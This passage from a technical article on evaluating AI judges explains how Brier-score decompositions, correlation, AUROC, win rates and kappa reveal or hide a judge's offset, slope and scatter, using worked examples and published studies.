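|---|---|---|
| Brier score | 0.221 | 0.212 |
| Average offset | +0.134 | +0.072 |
| Slope | 0.117 | 0.089 |
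| Scatter | 0.032 | 0.025 |

The difference in Brier score was not statistically significant, but the other three differences were. The Brier scores alone would not have shown that the Chinese group was more overconfident and gave noisier probabilities, but was better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones.

More knowledge can also increase scatter. In *Probabilistic Forecasts of Stock Prices and Earnings* (Yates, McDaniel and Brown, 1991), 14 undergraduate and 17 graduate students forecast changes in the share prices and earnings of 31 companies. The graduate students had taken more finance classes, but their forecasts were worse. Neither calibration nor slope differed significantly between the groups. The graduate students had more scatter, with a median of 0.230 for earnings, against 0.149 for the undergraduates. The researchers thought the graduate students were most likely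 responding to signs they wrongly believed were predictive, but could not rule out that the signs were useful and the students misused them.

Low scatter does not guarantee good judgment, since a judge that gives every answer 0.5 has no scatter. *The Covariance Decomposition of the Probability Score* (1995) compared estimates of patients' prospects made by physicians, by the patients themselves and by people who made decisions on the patients' behalf. The physicians were the most accurate overall, although they tended to be pessimistic. The patients' estimates had low scatter because most of them were in the most optimistic category.

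Scatter therefore has to be interpreted together with the slope. The squared Pearson correlation between scores and outcomes is slope²·v / (slope²·v + scatter), which is 0.04/0.044, or 0.91, for the ten answers. If a judge's scores are all squeezed into half the range, the slope halves and scatter falls to a quarter, but the correlation stays the same. Correlation measures scatter relative to the judge's signal, which is often more useful for comparing judges with different scales, but it does not show the amount of scatter in points.

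### The same split for numerical scores

Yates's form also works when the reference ratings are numbers. Let b be the slope of the judge's scores on the reference ratings, r·s_f/s_o in the notation of the previous section. Then

mean squared error = offset² + s_o²(1 − b)² + s_f²(1 − r²)

The last term is scatter, measured here around the straight line that best predicts the score from the rating. If the true relationship is curved, this term also includes the curve's deviation from that line. With many answers at each rating, one can avoid this by calculating the variance of the scores within each rating.

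For the ten temperature forecasts, b is 0.705. The table compares the three terms with Murphy's. Each set adds up to 10, but only the offset is the same in both.

| Part of the error | Murphy (1988) | Yates's form |
|---|---|---|
| Average offset, squared | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| Error from the slope of the line | 1.04 | 4.41 |
| Variation around the line | 8.32 | 4.95 |

Murphy's terms measure error from the line that best predicts the observation from the forecast, while Yates's measure it from the line that best predicts the forecast from the observation. These lines differ unless the correlation is perfect.

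On day 1, for example, the forecast was 5 degrees and the observation was −1, an error of 6 degrees. Murphy's line gives an expected observation of 2.3 after a forecast of 5, so 2.7 degrees of the error are systematic and 3.3 are residual. Yates's line gives an expected forecast of 4.3 when the observation is −1, so 5.3 degrees are systematic and only 0.7 are residual.

The two splits give the same figures, 0.35 and 3.05, for the erratic judge of the first section because its scores vary exactly as much as the human ratings. Scatter is smaller than the residual error when a judge bunches its scores together, and larger when it spreads them too widely.

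This also means that a correction can both improve a judge and increase its scatter. The best linear correction makes the temperature forecasts more accurate, but it also stretches them by 19%, which raises their scatter from 4.95 to 6.96. A developer who chose the version with less scatter would keep the less accurate one.

### The effect of binning

Murphy's 1973 split groups forecasts by value and needs several in each group. Weather forecasters who round to the nearest 10% repeat values often, but a judge that gives scores such as 0.83 and 0.847 may never repeat one. If no two answers have the same score, each group contains a single answer, and its share of good answers is either 0 or 1. Resolution is then perfect even if the scores are random, and the reliability term equals the whole Brier score.

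The usual solution is to sort the scores into bins, such as 0 to 0.1 and 0.1 to 0.2, and use each bin's average. Stephenson, Coelho and Jolliffe (2008), in *Two Extra Components in the Brier Score Decomposition*, showed that the three terms then no longer add up to the Brier score. To recover it, we must also add the variance of the forecasts within bins and subtract twice their covariance with the outcomes within bins. The ten answers show how much the choice of bins can matter.

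| Grouping of the ten scores | Reliability | Resolution | Uncertainty | Sum of the three terms | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six separate values | 0.104 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.104 | 0.104 |
| Two bins, divided at 0.6 | 0.100 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.100 | 0.104 |
| One bin | 0.010 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.260 | 0.104 |

With one bin, resolution is zero and reliability equals the squared offset. With two bins, the missing 0.004 is the variance within the bins, which equals the scatter because each bin contains only one kind of answer.

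Stephenson and colleagues tested the effect on 4,928 forecasts of whether the Pacific would be warmer than usual at points along the equator. The Brier score was 0.19, but with few bins the three terms added up to as much as 25% more than that. They were unsure whether coarse bins always make the sum too large, but the two-bin row of the table is a counterexample.

The error can be small. Stata's *brier*, the manual page for a command in a statistics package, analyses a pundit's forecasts of 20 basketball games. With the forecasts sorted into five groups, the three terms add up to 0.186, while the true Brier score is 0.183. Stephenson and colleagues recommend adding the two extra terms to resolution, which makes resolution less sensitive to the number of groups.

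Bins also help by putting more cases in each group, which makes the observed shares less noisy. With few cases, both reliability and resolution tend to come out too high. The Japanese students whom Yates and colleagues added to their 1989 comparison had answered 75 questions, so the researchers calculated these students' figures from sets of 29, to match the other groups.

Yates's split needs no bins and can be calculated from a handful of averages. Its terms still vary by chance in a small sample.

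### Choosing between the splits

The 1973 split suits someone who has a score and wants to know what it means. If a company releases every answer that scores at least 0.8, it needs to know what share of them are good. A reliability diagram plots the share of good answers against the score, so it shows this directly, along with where the scores need correcting.

Yates's split is more useful for finding out what is wrong with a judge. Yates and Curley (1985), in *Conditional distribution analyses of probabilistic forecasts*, recommend comparing people's forecasts for events that happened with their forecasts for events that did not. For an AI judge, this means plotting the scores of good and bad answers separately. A developer can then see whether the two groups of scores are too close together, both too high, or each too spread out.

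Yates thought that psychologists paid too much attention to calibration. He argued that resolution reflects a more fundamental skill, the ability to tell cases apart, while calibration is a matter of attaching the right numbers. He cited the meteorologist Frederick Sanders, who found that miscalibration typically accounted for much less of the error in weather forecasts than limited resolution did. In one training experiment Yates discussed, feedback improved people's calibration but left their resolution essentially unchanged. This adds to the case for choosing a judge by its potential skill and correcting its scores afterwards.

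However, a correction may not carry over to new material. Suppose a judge gives 0.8 to 80% of good answers and to 20% of bad ones, and 0.2 to all the others. If half the answers are good, the judge is perfectly calibrated and has no average offset. Now suppose it scores a batch in which only 10% are good, and treats good and bad answers as before. The slope, scatter and Brier score are still 0.36, 0.058 and 0.16. But only 31% of the answers with a score of 0.8 are good, and the judge's mean score is 0.26 above the true share of good answers. Always forecasting the base rate would now give a Brier score of 0.09, so the judge does worse than this baseline, though it did better when half the answers were good.

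## What rank correlation, AUROC and win rates ignore

Murphy's 1988 formula and Yates's split both have a separate term for the average offset, which correlation, AUROC and win rates lack. One can test which errors affect these three measures by altering a judge's scores and checking whether each measure changes.

### Four changes to a judge's scores

The table covers four changes to the scores. A constant adds the same number to every score, and a stretch multiplies every score by the same positive number. A rising curve bends the scale but keeps the scores in the same order, as squaring does for positive scores. Noise adds a different random amount to each score. The last two rows are included for contrast.

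| Measure | Constant | Stretch | Rising curve | Noise | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pearson correlation | Same | Same | Usually changes | Falls | It measures each score as a distance from the mean in standard deviations, which cancels any straight-line change |
| Spearman and Kendall correlation | Same | Same | Same | Falls | They use only the order of the scores |
| AUROC | Same | Same | Same | Moves towards 0.5 | It depends only on which answer in each true–false pair scores higher |
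| Win rate between two models | Same | Same | Same | Moves towards 50% | It depends only on which model's answer scores higher |
| Pass rate at a fixed mark | Changes | Changes | Changes | Usually changes | It compares each score with a fixed number |
| Mean squared error or Brier score | Changes | Changes | Changes | Rises | It compares each score with the reference rating itself |

The lenient judge from the first section gave ten answers the scores 1 to 10. Squaring those scores and dividing by 10 gives 0.1, 0.4, 0.9 and so on, up to 10. Spearman, Kendall and AUROC are still 1, and Pearson falls only to 0.97. But with a pass mark of 5, the judge now passes three answers instead of six, while people pass five. Noise has a much larger effect on correlation. Adding noise with the same standard deviation as the judge's original scores lowers Pearson from 1 to about 0.71.

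Afrin and Shihab (2026) prove the AUROC result in *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* by comparing the scores of one correct answer and one wrong answer. Applying the curve doesn't change which of the two scores higher, and a tie remains a tie. AUROC is an average over such pairs, so it can't change. The same reasoning covers Kendall correlation and win rates, which also count pairs.

These results depend on the scale having room for the change. If the lenient judge became three points more lenient but could not go above 10, it would give 10 to each of the four best answers. Spearman would fall only to 0.97, although the judge's scores would no longer distinguish those four answers.

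### Correlation and scatter

Correlation is unaffected by the offset and only partly reflects scatter. It measures scatter relative to the slope, so two judges with the same correlation can have very different amounts of scatter.

Suppose three judges score a set of answers, half of which are good. For each type of answer, each judge gives the two listed scores equally often.

| | Narrow judge | Wide judge | Widest judge |
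|---|---|---|---|
| Scores of good answers | 0.5 or 0.7 | 0.5 or 0.9 | 0.5 or 1 |
| Scores of bad answers | 0.3 or 0.5 | 0.1 or 0.5 | 0 or 0.5 |
| Slope | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Scatter | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.0625 |
| Pearson correlation | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| AUROC | 0.875 | 0.875 | 0.875 |
| Brier score | 0.17 | 0.13 | 0.125 |

None of the judges has an average offset, so by Yates's split the Brier score is 0.25 × (1 − slope)² + scatter. This is 0.16 + 0.01 = 0.17 for the narrow judge and 0.09 + 0.04 = 0.13 for the wide judge. The wide judge has four times as much scatter but a smaller error, because its scores for good and bad answers are further apart. The widest judge has the most scatter and is perfectly calibrated. All the answers it scores 0 are bad, all those it scores 1 are good, and half of those it scores 0.5 are good.

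The correlation r determines the ratio of scatter variance to the variance that comes from real differences in quality. This ratio is 1/r² − 1, which is 3 at a correlation of 0.5, 1 at 0.71 and 0.23 at 0.9. If the standard deviation of the judge's scores, s_f, is also known, the scatter variance is s_f²(1 − r²). The offset can't be calculated from r and s_f, because it depends on the judge's mean score and the mean reference rating.

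The correlation also depends on how much the answers differ in quality. If a judge has a slope of 0.8 and scatter with a standard deviation of one point, its correlation with reference ratings that have a standard deviation of 2 is 0.85. On a set of more similar answers, where the ratings have a standard deviation of 1, the correlation is 0.62. The judge's scatter is the same in both cases, so a validation set full of very good and very bad answers gives a higher correlation than the judge will have on answers of similar quality.

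### Averaging over many items

System-level correlation hides scatter in another way, because averaging each model's scores removes most of the noise before anyone calculates the correlation. Suppose the quality of a group of models varies with a standard deviation of 0.3, all of a model's answers are equally good, and a judge's score for each answer is the model's quality plus noise with a standard deviation of 1. The item-level correlation between score and quality is

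0.3 / √(0.3² + 1²) = 0.29

Averaging 100 answers per model divides the noise variance by 100, so the system-level correlation is

0.3 / √(0.3² + 0.1²) = 0.95

The system-level correlation would be 0.69 with 10 answers per model and 0.99 with 1,000. Someone who ranks models on 100 prompts can rely on the 0.95, but for someone who uses the same judge to block single bad answers, the relevant correlation is 0.29. A paper that reports only the system-level correlation doesn't show this difference.

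Researchers sometimes average for a good statistical reason. *Eye of Judgement* (2025), which tests judges of Russian-language models, calculates Spearman correlation by model and type of task rather than by single criterion because chance changes in rank are large in small samples. Even with averaging, one of the judges tested, M-Prometheus-14B, showed essentially no association with the experts' ratings.

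Averaging also doesn't remove an error that all of a model's answers share. An offset that is the same for every model is not reduced at all, and neither the item-level nor the system-level correlation reflects it. If the judge favours some models over others, the correlation falls. In the example, favouritism with a standard deviation of 0.1 would lower the system-level correlation from 0.95 to 0.90, and no number of extra prompts could raise it above 0.95.

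### AUROC and the pass mark

In the previous section, a judge gave five good answers scores between 0.7 and 0.9 and five bad ones scores between 0.3 and 0.5. At a pass mark of 0.55, it passes all the good answers and none of the bad ones. If all ten scores drop by 0.3, AUROC stays at 1, but only one of the five good answers, now scored 0.6, still passes.

The same problem arises with models that predict a patient's risk of disease. *Calibration* (Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues, 2019) describes a test of two models of heart disease risk on 2 million British patients. QRISK2-2011 had an AUROC of 0.771 and was well calibrated. NICE Framingham had a slightly higher AUROC, 0.776, but overestimated risk. Doctors traditionally considered treatment when the risk of heart disease over the next ten years reached 20%. At that threshold, QRISK2-2011 would select 110 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to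 74 for treatment, while NICE Framingham, despite its higher AUROC, would select 206.

A single AUROC can also hide offsets that differ between groups. In *Ethnicity and prediction of cardiovascular disease*, a British study of three ethnic groups, QRISK2 and a Framingham score both had an AUROC of 0.72 among men. But the Framingham score overestimated risk for African Caribbean men, while QRISK2's predictions were closer to the observed risk. For South Asian women, the two scores predicted only 52% and 43% of the observed risk.

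Two models' scores for how likely their answers are to be correct can also have similar AUROCs but differ widely in calibration. Researchers usually measure calibration by sorting answers into bins by score and averaging the gap between the scores and the share of correct answers in each bin. This average is the *expected calibration error*, and 0 is perfect. *Know When You're Wrong* (Xie, Liu and Yao, 2026) tested five open models on benchmarks including HellaSwag, which is multiple-choice. On HellaSwag, the confidence scores of GLM4 9B and Gemma3 12B had AUROCs of 0.827 and 0.804, but their calibration errors were 0.016 and 0.181.

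*Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models* (Alves and Vermeersch, 2026) compared eight ways of predicting whether an answer is right. A small model answered 10,705 questions, mostly about a given passage, and got 81% right. The table shows five of the eight methods. "Rescaling" means fitting a rising S-shaped curve to the scores, which leaves AUROC unchanged. The last column gives the largest share of answers that a company could accept without human review if 95% of the accepted answers had to be correct.

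| Method | AUROC | Calibration error | Brier score | Brier score after rescaling | Accepted at 95% accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier that reads the model's internal state | 0.88 | 0.22 | 0.16 | 0.09 | 62.1% |
| Average probability of the answer's words | 0.80 | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.10 | 15.4% |
| Linear classifier that reads the text | 0.80 | 0.23 | 0.18 | 0.10 | 9.0% |
| Random forest that reads the text | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.19 | 0.10 | 22.7% |
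| AI judge | 0.72 | 0.07 | 0.15 | 0.13 | 0.5% |

Three of the methods have an AUROC of 0.80, but their calibration errors range from 0.11 to 0.30. They also differ in how many answers a company could accept under a strict accuracy target. That number depends only on the answers with the highest scores, while AUROC averages over the whole ranking. Two methods can make the same number of ranking mistakes overall but differ in how many are near the top.

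The AI judge had one of the lowest calibration errors but was almost useless for this purpose. Its scores clustered near the share of answers that were correct, and it used only 13 different values, which left few possible thresholds. The judge was a small model grading its own answers, and a stronger one might do better.

Afrin and Shihab measured the calibration of eight small open models as judges. Each model gave the probability that an answer was correct, on eight kinds of task from arithmetic to summarising. The average AUROC was 0.611 and the average calibration error was 0.393. They then used 16 labelled answers from each task to fit a correction called temperature scaling, which converts each probability to log-odds and divides the result by a constant. The calibration error fell to 0.254, while AUROC stayed at 0.611.

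In a separate test, each judge's scores were rescaled with a curve fitted on other tasks. Such a curve preserves the order of the scores unless it is completely flat. After the rescaling, the share of answers accepted at a pass mark of 0.5 fell from 74% to 37%. Someone tracking only AUROC would have seen little or no sign of this drop.

### Win rates

A win rate discards the size of each difference. If model X beats model Y by one point on six of ten questions and loses by five points on the other four, X has a win rate of 60%, but its average score is 1.4 points lower than Y's.

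Win rates ignore how strongly a judge prefers one answer to another, though this information can reduce the number of prompts needed to compare two models. In the Arena-Hard-v2.0 benchmark, a judge compares each model's answers with those of one fixed opponent and chooses among five verdicts, from a clear win to a clear loss. Calculating a win rate reduces these to win, tie or loss. In *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection*, Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) calculated how many prompts it takes to separate two models when one does better on 55% of the prompts that distinguish them. A test that counts only which model did better needs 1,143 prompts, while one that also uses the strength of the verdicts needs about 930, which is still more than the benchmark's 750.

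Leniency that applies equally to both models cancels out, because adding a point to both scores leaves the winner unchanged. Leniency towards one of them does not cancel, and a win rate cannot distinguish it from real quality. Suppose the judge's score for each answer is the model's true quality, plus any leniency towards that model, plus normally distributed noise. Then

win rate of X = Φ((true gap + leniency towards X) / (noise × √2))

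Here Φ(z) is the share of a normal distribution that lies below the point z standard deviations above its mean, and "noise" is the standard deviation of the noise in a single score. The √2 appears because both scores are noisy.

| True gap in X's favour | Leniency towards X | Noise | Win rate of X |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 76% |
| 1 | 0 | 2 | 64% |
| 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 64% |
| 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 64% |
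| 1 | −1 | 1 | 50% |

A win rate of 64% can mean that model X is a full point better and the judge is noisy, or that the models are equal and the judge favours X by half a point. More questions would give a more precise estimate of the win rate but wouldn't show which explanation is true.

In the automatic benchmark AlpacaEval, GPT-4 Turbo compares a model's answers to 805 instructions with a baseline model's answers. For each instruction, it gives the probability that it prefers the model's answer, and the average is the model's win rate. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) tested the baseline model against its own ordinary answers. Its win rate was 22.9% when it was told to be as concise as possible and 64.3% when it was told to give as much detail as possible. Some of this gap may reflect real quality, since a detailed answer can be more useful. But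 when the paper used a regression to estimate the win rate for answers of equal length, the range shrank to between 41.9% and 51.6%.

### Leaderboards checked by rank correlation

The usual standard for automatic leaderboards is Chatbot Arena, a website where people put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. Its ranking comes from the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each model a strength s and sets the chance that model i beats model j at

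e^(s_i) / (e^(s_i) + e^(s_j))

A strength difference of 0.4 means people prefer the stronger model about 60% of the time, and a difference of 2.2 means about 90%.

Developers of automatic leaderboards commonly report how well their rankings correlate with Chatbot Arena's. *Re-evaluating Automatic LLM System Ranking for Alignment with Human Preference* (2025) took 18 high-ranking models, treated their order on Chatbot Arena as the truth, and calculated Spearman and Kendall correlations with it. *Decentralized Arena* (2025) used Spearman correlation to check an automatic leaderboard with sets of 15, 30 and 66 models.

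Rank correlation does not show whether a leaderboard's win rates are right. The original AlpacaEval had a Spearman correlation of 0.94 with Chatbot Arena across 38 models, even though length strongly affected its win rates. Controlling for length raised the correlation to 0.98, though the evidence for an improvement was not conclusive (p = 0.07). Individual win rates changed much more. The June 2023 version of GPT-4 rose 20 places as its win rate against the baseline nearly doubled, from 15.8% to 30.2%.

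Dubois and colleagues chose Spearman because win rates and Chatbot Arena ratings are on different scales related by a curve, and the shape of that curve would lower a leaderboard's Pearson correlation. For a more direct check, one can use the same curve to convert the difference between two models' ratings into the share of votes the stronger one should win, and compare this share with the judge's win rate. The two need not match exactly, because Chatbot Arena and an automatic benchmark use different questions, but a large difference would be worth investigating.

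Li, Chiang and colleagues (2024) introduced the first Arena-Hard in *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks*. They pointed out that Spearman correlation does not distinguish a benchmark that ranks one model above another with a probability of 0.60 from one that does so with a probability of 0.90. They therefore added a Brier score for predictions of which model in a pair is better, and a measure called confidence agreement. If the benchmark and Chatbot Arena both separate a pair of models with statistical confidence, the pair counts +1 when they agree on the order and −1 when they disagree. If either cannot separate the models, the pair counts 0. The table shows the results for 20 models.

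| Benchmark | Spearman correlation | Brier score for pairs | Confidence agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arena-Hard-Auto | 93.2% | 0.069 | 90.9% |
| AlpacaEval 2.0, length-controlled | 91.9% | 0.11 | 82.5% |
| MT-Bench | 89.9% | 0.09 | 26.6% |

The benchmarks' Spearman correlations are within four points of each other. But MT-Bench could confidently separate only 22.6% of model pairs, so it was of little use for comparing similar models. AlpacaEval had a higher correlation than MT-Bench but a worse Brier score.

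A high correlation can also depend on which models the check includes. In the averaging example, the system-level correlation over 100 prompts was 0.95 when the models' quality had a standard deviation of 0.3. If the standard deviation were 0.1, the correlation would be 0.71 with the same judge and number of prompts. A leaderboard checked on both strong and weak models may therefore be much less reliable for the few at the top, which are often the ones people want to compare.

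Don-Yehiya and colleagues later found much lower agreement when they had DeepSeek-V3 judge 22 models on Arena-Hard-v2.0, using each model in turn as the fixed opponent. The Kendall correlation between the judge's rankings and Chatbot Arena's averaged 0.48, so the judge and human voters ordered about 74% of model pairs the same way. The correlation ranged from 0.32 to 0.58 depending on the opponent. It was lowest when the opponent was o3, the strongest model in the set. o3 beat every other model on about 500 of the 750 prompts, so those prompts gave no information about how the others compared.

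The same rankings had an average Kendall correlation of 0.90 with the ranking the judge produced when it compared every model with every other. Most of the disagreement with people must therefore come from differences between the judge's preferences and the voters', or between the benchmark's prompts and the questions people ask on the website, rather than from the shortcut of using one opponent. A rank correlation cannot separate these two causes.

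### When order is enough

Some researchers need only the order of the scores, as does someone picking the best of several answers. *Auditing the Judge* (2026) deliberately leaves out calibration measures. Its results all depend on the order of the scores, and training had shifted the scale of its classifiers' scores, so treating them as probabilities would have been misleading. According to the paper, users who need probabilities must fit and validate a separate calibration step.

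Other studies also support choosing a judge by its ranking and correcting its scale afterwards. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) examined the confidence that language models state in words. Rescaling this confidence with a fitted rising curve cut its calibration error from 0.16–0.27 to 0.005–0.032. Its AUROC was only 0.53–0.60, and no such curve could improve it. For this reason, *Forecast verification* calls the area under the ROC curve a measure of "potential usefulness".

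In Alves and Vermeersch's comparison, the classifier that read the model's internal state initially had a Brier score no better than that of always giving the average success rate. Rescaling cut its calibration error from 0.22 to 0.006 and gave it the best Brier score of all eight methods. Similarly, in *Development of risk models of incident hypertension using machine learning*, an older Framingham model ranked people about as well as newly developed models but overestimated their risk of high blood pressure. At higher predicted risks, acting on its predictions would have done more harm than good by the study's measure. A simple recalibration kept its ranking and made it nearly as useful as the best new model.

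Reporting only calibration would be no better than reporting only correlation. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (Ghosh, Kumar and Garg, 2026) compared confidence signals on 842 questions, of which the models answered 28% correctly. Confidence stated in words had a calibration error of 0.037, against 0.070 for a signal based on how often repeated answers agreed. But the agreement signal had twice the resolution and a better Brier score, 0.147 against 0.171. Stated confidence had a low calibration error because it stayed close to the average success rate.

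The case for putting order first depends on having labels from the material the judge will score. When Afrin and Shihab fitted an S-shaped correction on one task and applied it to another, the Brier score got worse in 34% of cases, compared with only 9% for temperature scaling with 16 labels from the new task. Alves and Vermeersch tried their best classifier on six new sets of questions, where the model answered 65% correctly instead of 81%. The classifier still ranked answers better than any other method, but the accuracy of the answers it accepted at a threshold of 0.5 fell from 95% to 88%.

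Users who need only a ranking still have to check how accurate it is. According to *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026), confidence scores for factual questions typically have an AUROC between 0.70 and 0.85. In the paper's simulation with an AUROC of 0.71, cutting the error rate from 25% to 5% required discarding 52% of the correct answers.

Asking a judge to compare answers directly can recover information about their order that its scores are too coarse to express. The judge in Landesberg's study could score from 0 to 100 but used only about 20 different values, and it gave equal scores to two answers to the same prompt about 67% of the time. In a separate test on 7,000 pairs of answers, Landesberg asked the same judge to compare the two answers directly. Ties fell from 60% to 4%, and the judge's choices captured 61% of the possible improvement over random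 choice, up from 21%.

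## Surveys of how published studies validate their judges

Many papers that use an AI judge never check it against human ratings. *What Are We Measuring in NLG?* (Yang, Feldhus and colleagues, 2026) examined 3,334 papers on text generation from four conferences between 2020 and 2025. Fewer than 1% of those published before 2023 used an AI judge, compared with 46% of those published in 2025. Of the 679 papers that used one over the whole period, only 254 (37%) compared its verdicts with human ratings. Another 179 had both a judge and human raters but reported no comparison. In about three quarters of those, the judge and the raters assessed at least one of the same qualities, so a comparison was probably possible.

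Medical research has a similar gap. *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (Li, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) covers 49 healthcare studies. Of these, 13 involved no human experts, and the other 36 involved a median of three. Only 13 of the 49 tested the judge for any kind of bias.

When researchers do validate a judge, they mostly use the same few statistics. *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2024) names percentage agreement, Cohen's kappa and Spearman correlation. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) argues that the field adopted correlation as its main criterion without asking which aspects of human judgment the scores track. None of these statistics shows whether the judge scores too high or too low.

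### What 24 papers report

In *Agreement Metrics for LLM-as-Judge Evaluation*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) coded 24 papers by the kind of verdict and the statistics reported. The table groups the papers by their main category.

| Main category | Papers | Typical statistics |
|---|---|---|
| Graded scores | 11 | Pearson, Spearman or Kendall correlation, sometimes several together |
| Choice between two answers | 7 | Agreement, accuracy or win rate |
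| Yes/no verdicts | 3 | Agreement, classifier measures, or correlations of summed answers |
| Panels of judges | 2 | Depends on the task |
| Several kinds of label | 1 | Kappa for categories, Spearman for grades |

None of the 24 entries mentions an average offset. But the entries are only a line or two long, and offsets were not part of the coding, so some of the papers may report one. The sample is also small and fairly old for this field, with 14 of the papers dating from 2023, and Rao and Callison-Burch do not present it as a comprehensive survey.

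Even a complete survey could only count what papers report. An unreported offset may be zero, and reporting a judge's offset carefully doesn't make the judge good. We need experiments that compare judges' scores with human ratings to find out how wrong the judges are.

### Five names for one number

For yes/no verdicts, several of the usual statistics are the same number. Suppose people and judge A each pass or fail 100 answers.

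| | People pass | People fail | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A passes | 48 | 22 | 70 |
| Judge A fails | 2 | 28 | 30 |
| Total | 50 | 50 | 100 |

A table like this is called a confusion matrix. If a pass counts as 1 and a fail as 0, the Pearson correlation between the two sets of verdicts is

(48 × 28 − 22 × 2) / √(70 × 30 × 50 × 50) = 1300/2291 = 0.57

Statisticians call this the phi coefficient, and machine-learning researchers call it the Matthews correlation coefficient.

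For Spearman correlation, the 50 answers that people failed share the rank 25.5, and the 50 they passed share 75.5. The judge's verdicts become 15.5 and 65.5. Each set still has only two values, so ranking only shifts and stretches the scale, which leaves the Pearson correlation unchanged.

Kendall correlation compares how the judge and people order pairs of answers. They give the same order to the 48 × 28 = 1,344 pairs in which both passed one answer and both failed the other, and opposite orders to the 22 × 2 = 44 pairs made up of one error of each kind. The difference is again 1,300. Tau-b, the version that corrects for ties, divides this difference by the square root of the product of two counts, the pairs the judge separates (70 × 30) and the pairs people separate (50 × 50), which again gives 0.57.

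A paper that lists all five coefficients for yes/no verdicts therefore provides one piece of evidence, not five. The algebra is old, but Rao and Callison-Burch apply it to AI judges because many developers now grade answers against checklists of yes/no criteria. Their table contains no clear case of this mistake. Most papers that report several correlations do so for graded scores, where the coefficients differ and each can be informative.

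### When kappa falls below phi

Cohen's kappa does add something. For judge A, it is

2 × 1300 / (70 × 50 + 30 × 50) = 2600/5000 = 0.52

The two products in the denominator are the judge's passes times people's fails (3,500) and the judge's fails times people's passes (1,500). Kappa divides 1,300 by their ordinary average, 2,500. Phi divides 1,300 by their geometric mean, the square root of their product, which is 2,291. The ordinary average is larger than the geometric mean unless the two products are equal, which happens only when the judge and people have the same pass rate. So if kappa is closer to zero than phi, the judge has an average offset.

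The next table adds two judges of the same 100 answers. Precision is the share of the answers the judge passed that people also passed, and recall is the share of the answers people passed that the judge also passed.

| | Judge A | Judge B | Judge C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passes among the 50 answers people passed | 48 | 38 | 28 |
| Passes among the 50 answers people failed | 22 | 12 | 2 |
| Average offset, in percentage points | +20 | 0 | −20 |
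| Accuracy | 76% | 76% | 76% |
| Phi | 0.57 | 0.52 | 0.57 |
| Kappa | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| Precision | 69% | 76% | 93% |
| Recall | 96% | 76% | 56% |

Judge A is lenient and judge C is strict, but they have the same accuracy, phi and kappa. Swapping the pass and fail labels in both sets of ratings turns a lenient judge into a strict one, but it doesn't change these statistics because they treat passes and fails alike. Swapping the judge's ratings with the people's also turns a lenient judge into a strict one and leaves the statistics unchanged.

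Phi is higher for the two judges with an offset than for judge B, which has none. All three have a slope of 0.52 in Yates's sense, but judge B has more scatter (0.182 against 0.142), which lowers its correlation. Phi still partly reflects an offset, because a yes/no verdict cannot be shifted by a constant. If a judge passed all 50 good answers and 20 of the bad ones, leniency would be its only fault, and its phi would be 0.65.

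Rao and Callison-Burch write that the gap between phi and kappa measures how far the judge's pass rate differs from the human one, but it is a weak measure of this. Judge A's offset of 20 points produces a gap of only 0.05, and with the same phi an offset of 10 points would produce a gap of about 0.01. A judge that passed 70% of answers at random would have the same offset as judge A, but phi and kappa would both be about zero, so there would be no gap. Anyone who has the confusion matrix can get the offset by subtracting one pass rate from the other.

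Yang and colleagues used language models to read the papers in their survey, and checked the results by hand on a sample of 110. The models and people agreed 95% of the time on whether a paper used an AI judge. Recall was 1 and precision 0.84, so all the errors were papers wrongly counted as using a judge. Recall divided by precision gives the ratio of the models' positive verdicts to people's, which here is 1.19. These figures imply that the models counted about 31 papers where people counted 26. Phi would then be 0.89 and kappa 0.88, values that give little indication that the count was a fifth too high. A later filtering step removed many papers that did not belong in the survey, so the final counts should be less inflated.

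The confusion matrix is even more useful when there are more than two labels. For *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (2026), a human annotator relabelled 521 citation fields that a judge had sorted into three classes, F, P and S. Agreement was 80.4% and kappa 0.67. The matrix shows that the judge used F 158 times and the annotator only 112 times. Much of the disagreement came from two of the nine types of field. Without those two, kappa was 0.84, so correcting the instructions for them might fix many of the errors.

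*MÖVE* (2026), a German public-sector benchmark, made a similar comparison for graded scores. It measured agreement among three judges with Krippendorff's alpha, which compares the scores themselves, and Spearman correlation, which compares only their rank order. If the judges had differed mainly in leniency, alpha would have been well below Spearman. The two were nearly identical, so *MÖVE* concluded that differences in calibration did not explain the low agreement on some measures. This test compares the judges only with each other, so it cannot detect an offset from human ratings that all three share.

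### Answers the judge does not score

Judges sometimes return a tie, a refusal, or a statement that they lack the information to decide. Rao and Callison-Burch found that some papers leave these cases out, others count them under one of the valid labels, and almost none present the treatment as a deliberate choice.

The way a study handles "cannot assess" labels affects its results. In a worked example with 100 answers, Rao and Callison-Burch let both the judge and the human use this label. Leaving out every answer that either of them labeled this way gives an accuracy of 71% and a kappa of 0.42. Counting "cannot assess" as a fail gives 70% and 0.39, and keeping it as a third label gives 60% and 0.37.

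Leaving out abstentions can also hide an offset. Suppose people pass 60 of 100 answers. A judge abstains on 20 of those 60 and agrees with people on the other 80 answers, so it shows no offset on the answers it scored. But if a product blocks every answer the judge doesn't pass, only 40% of answers get through, which is 20 points below the human pass rate.

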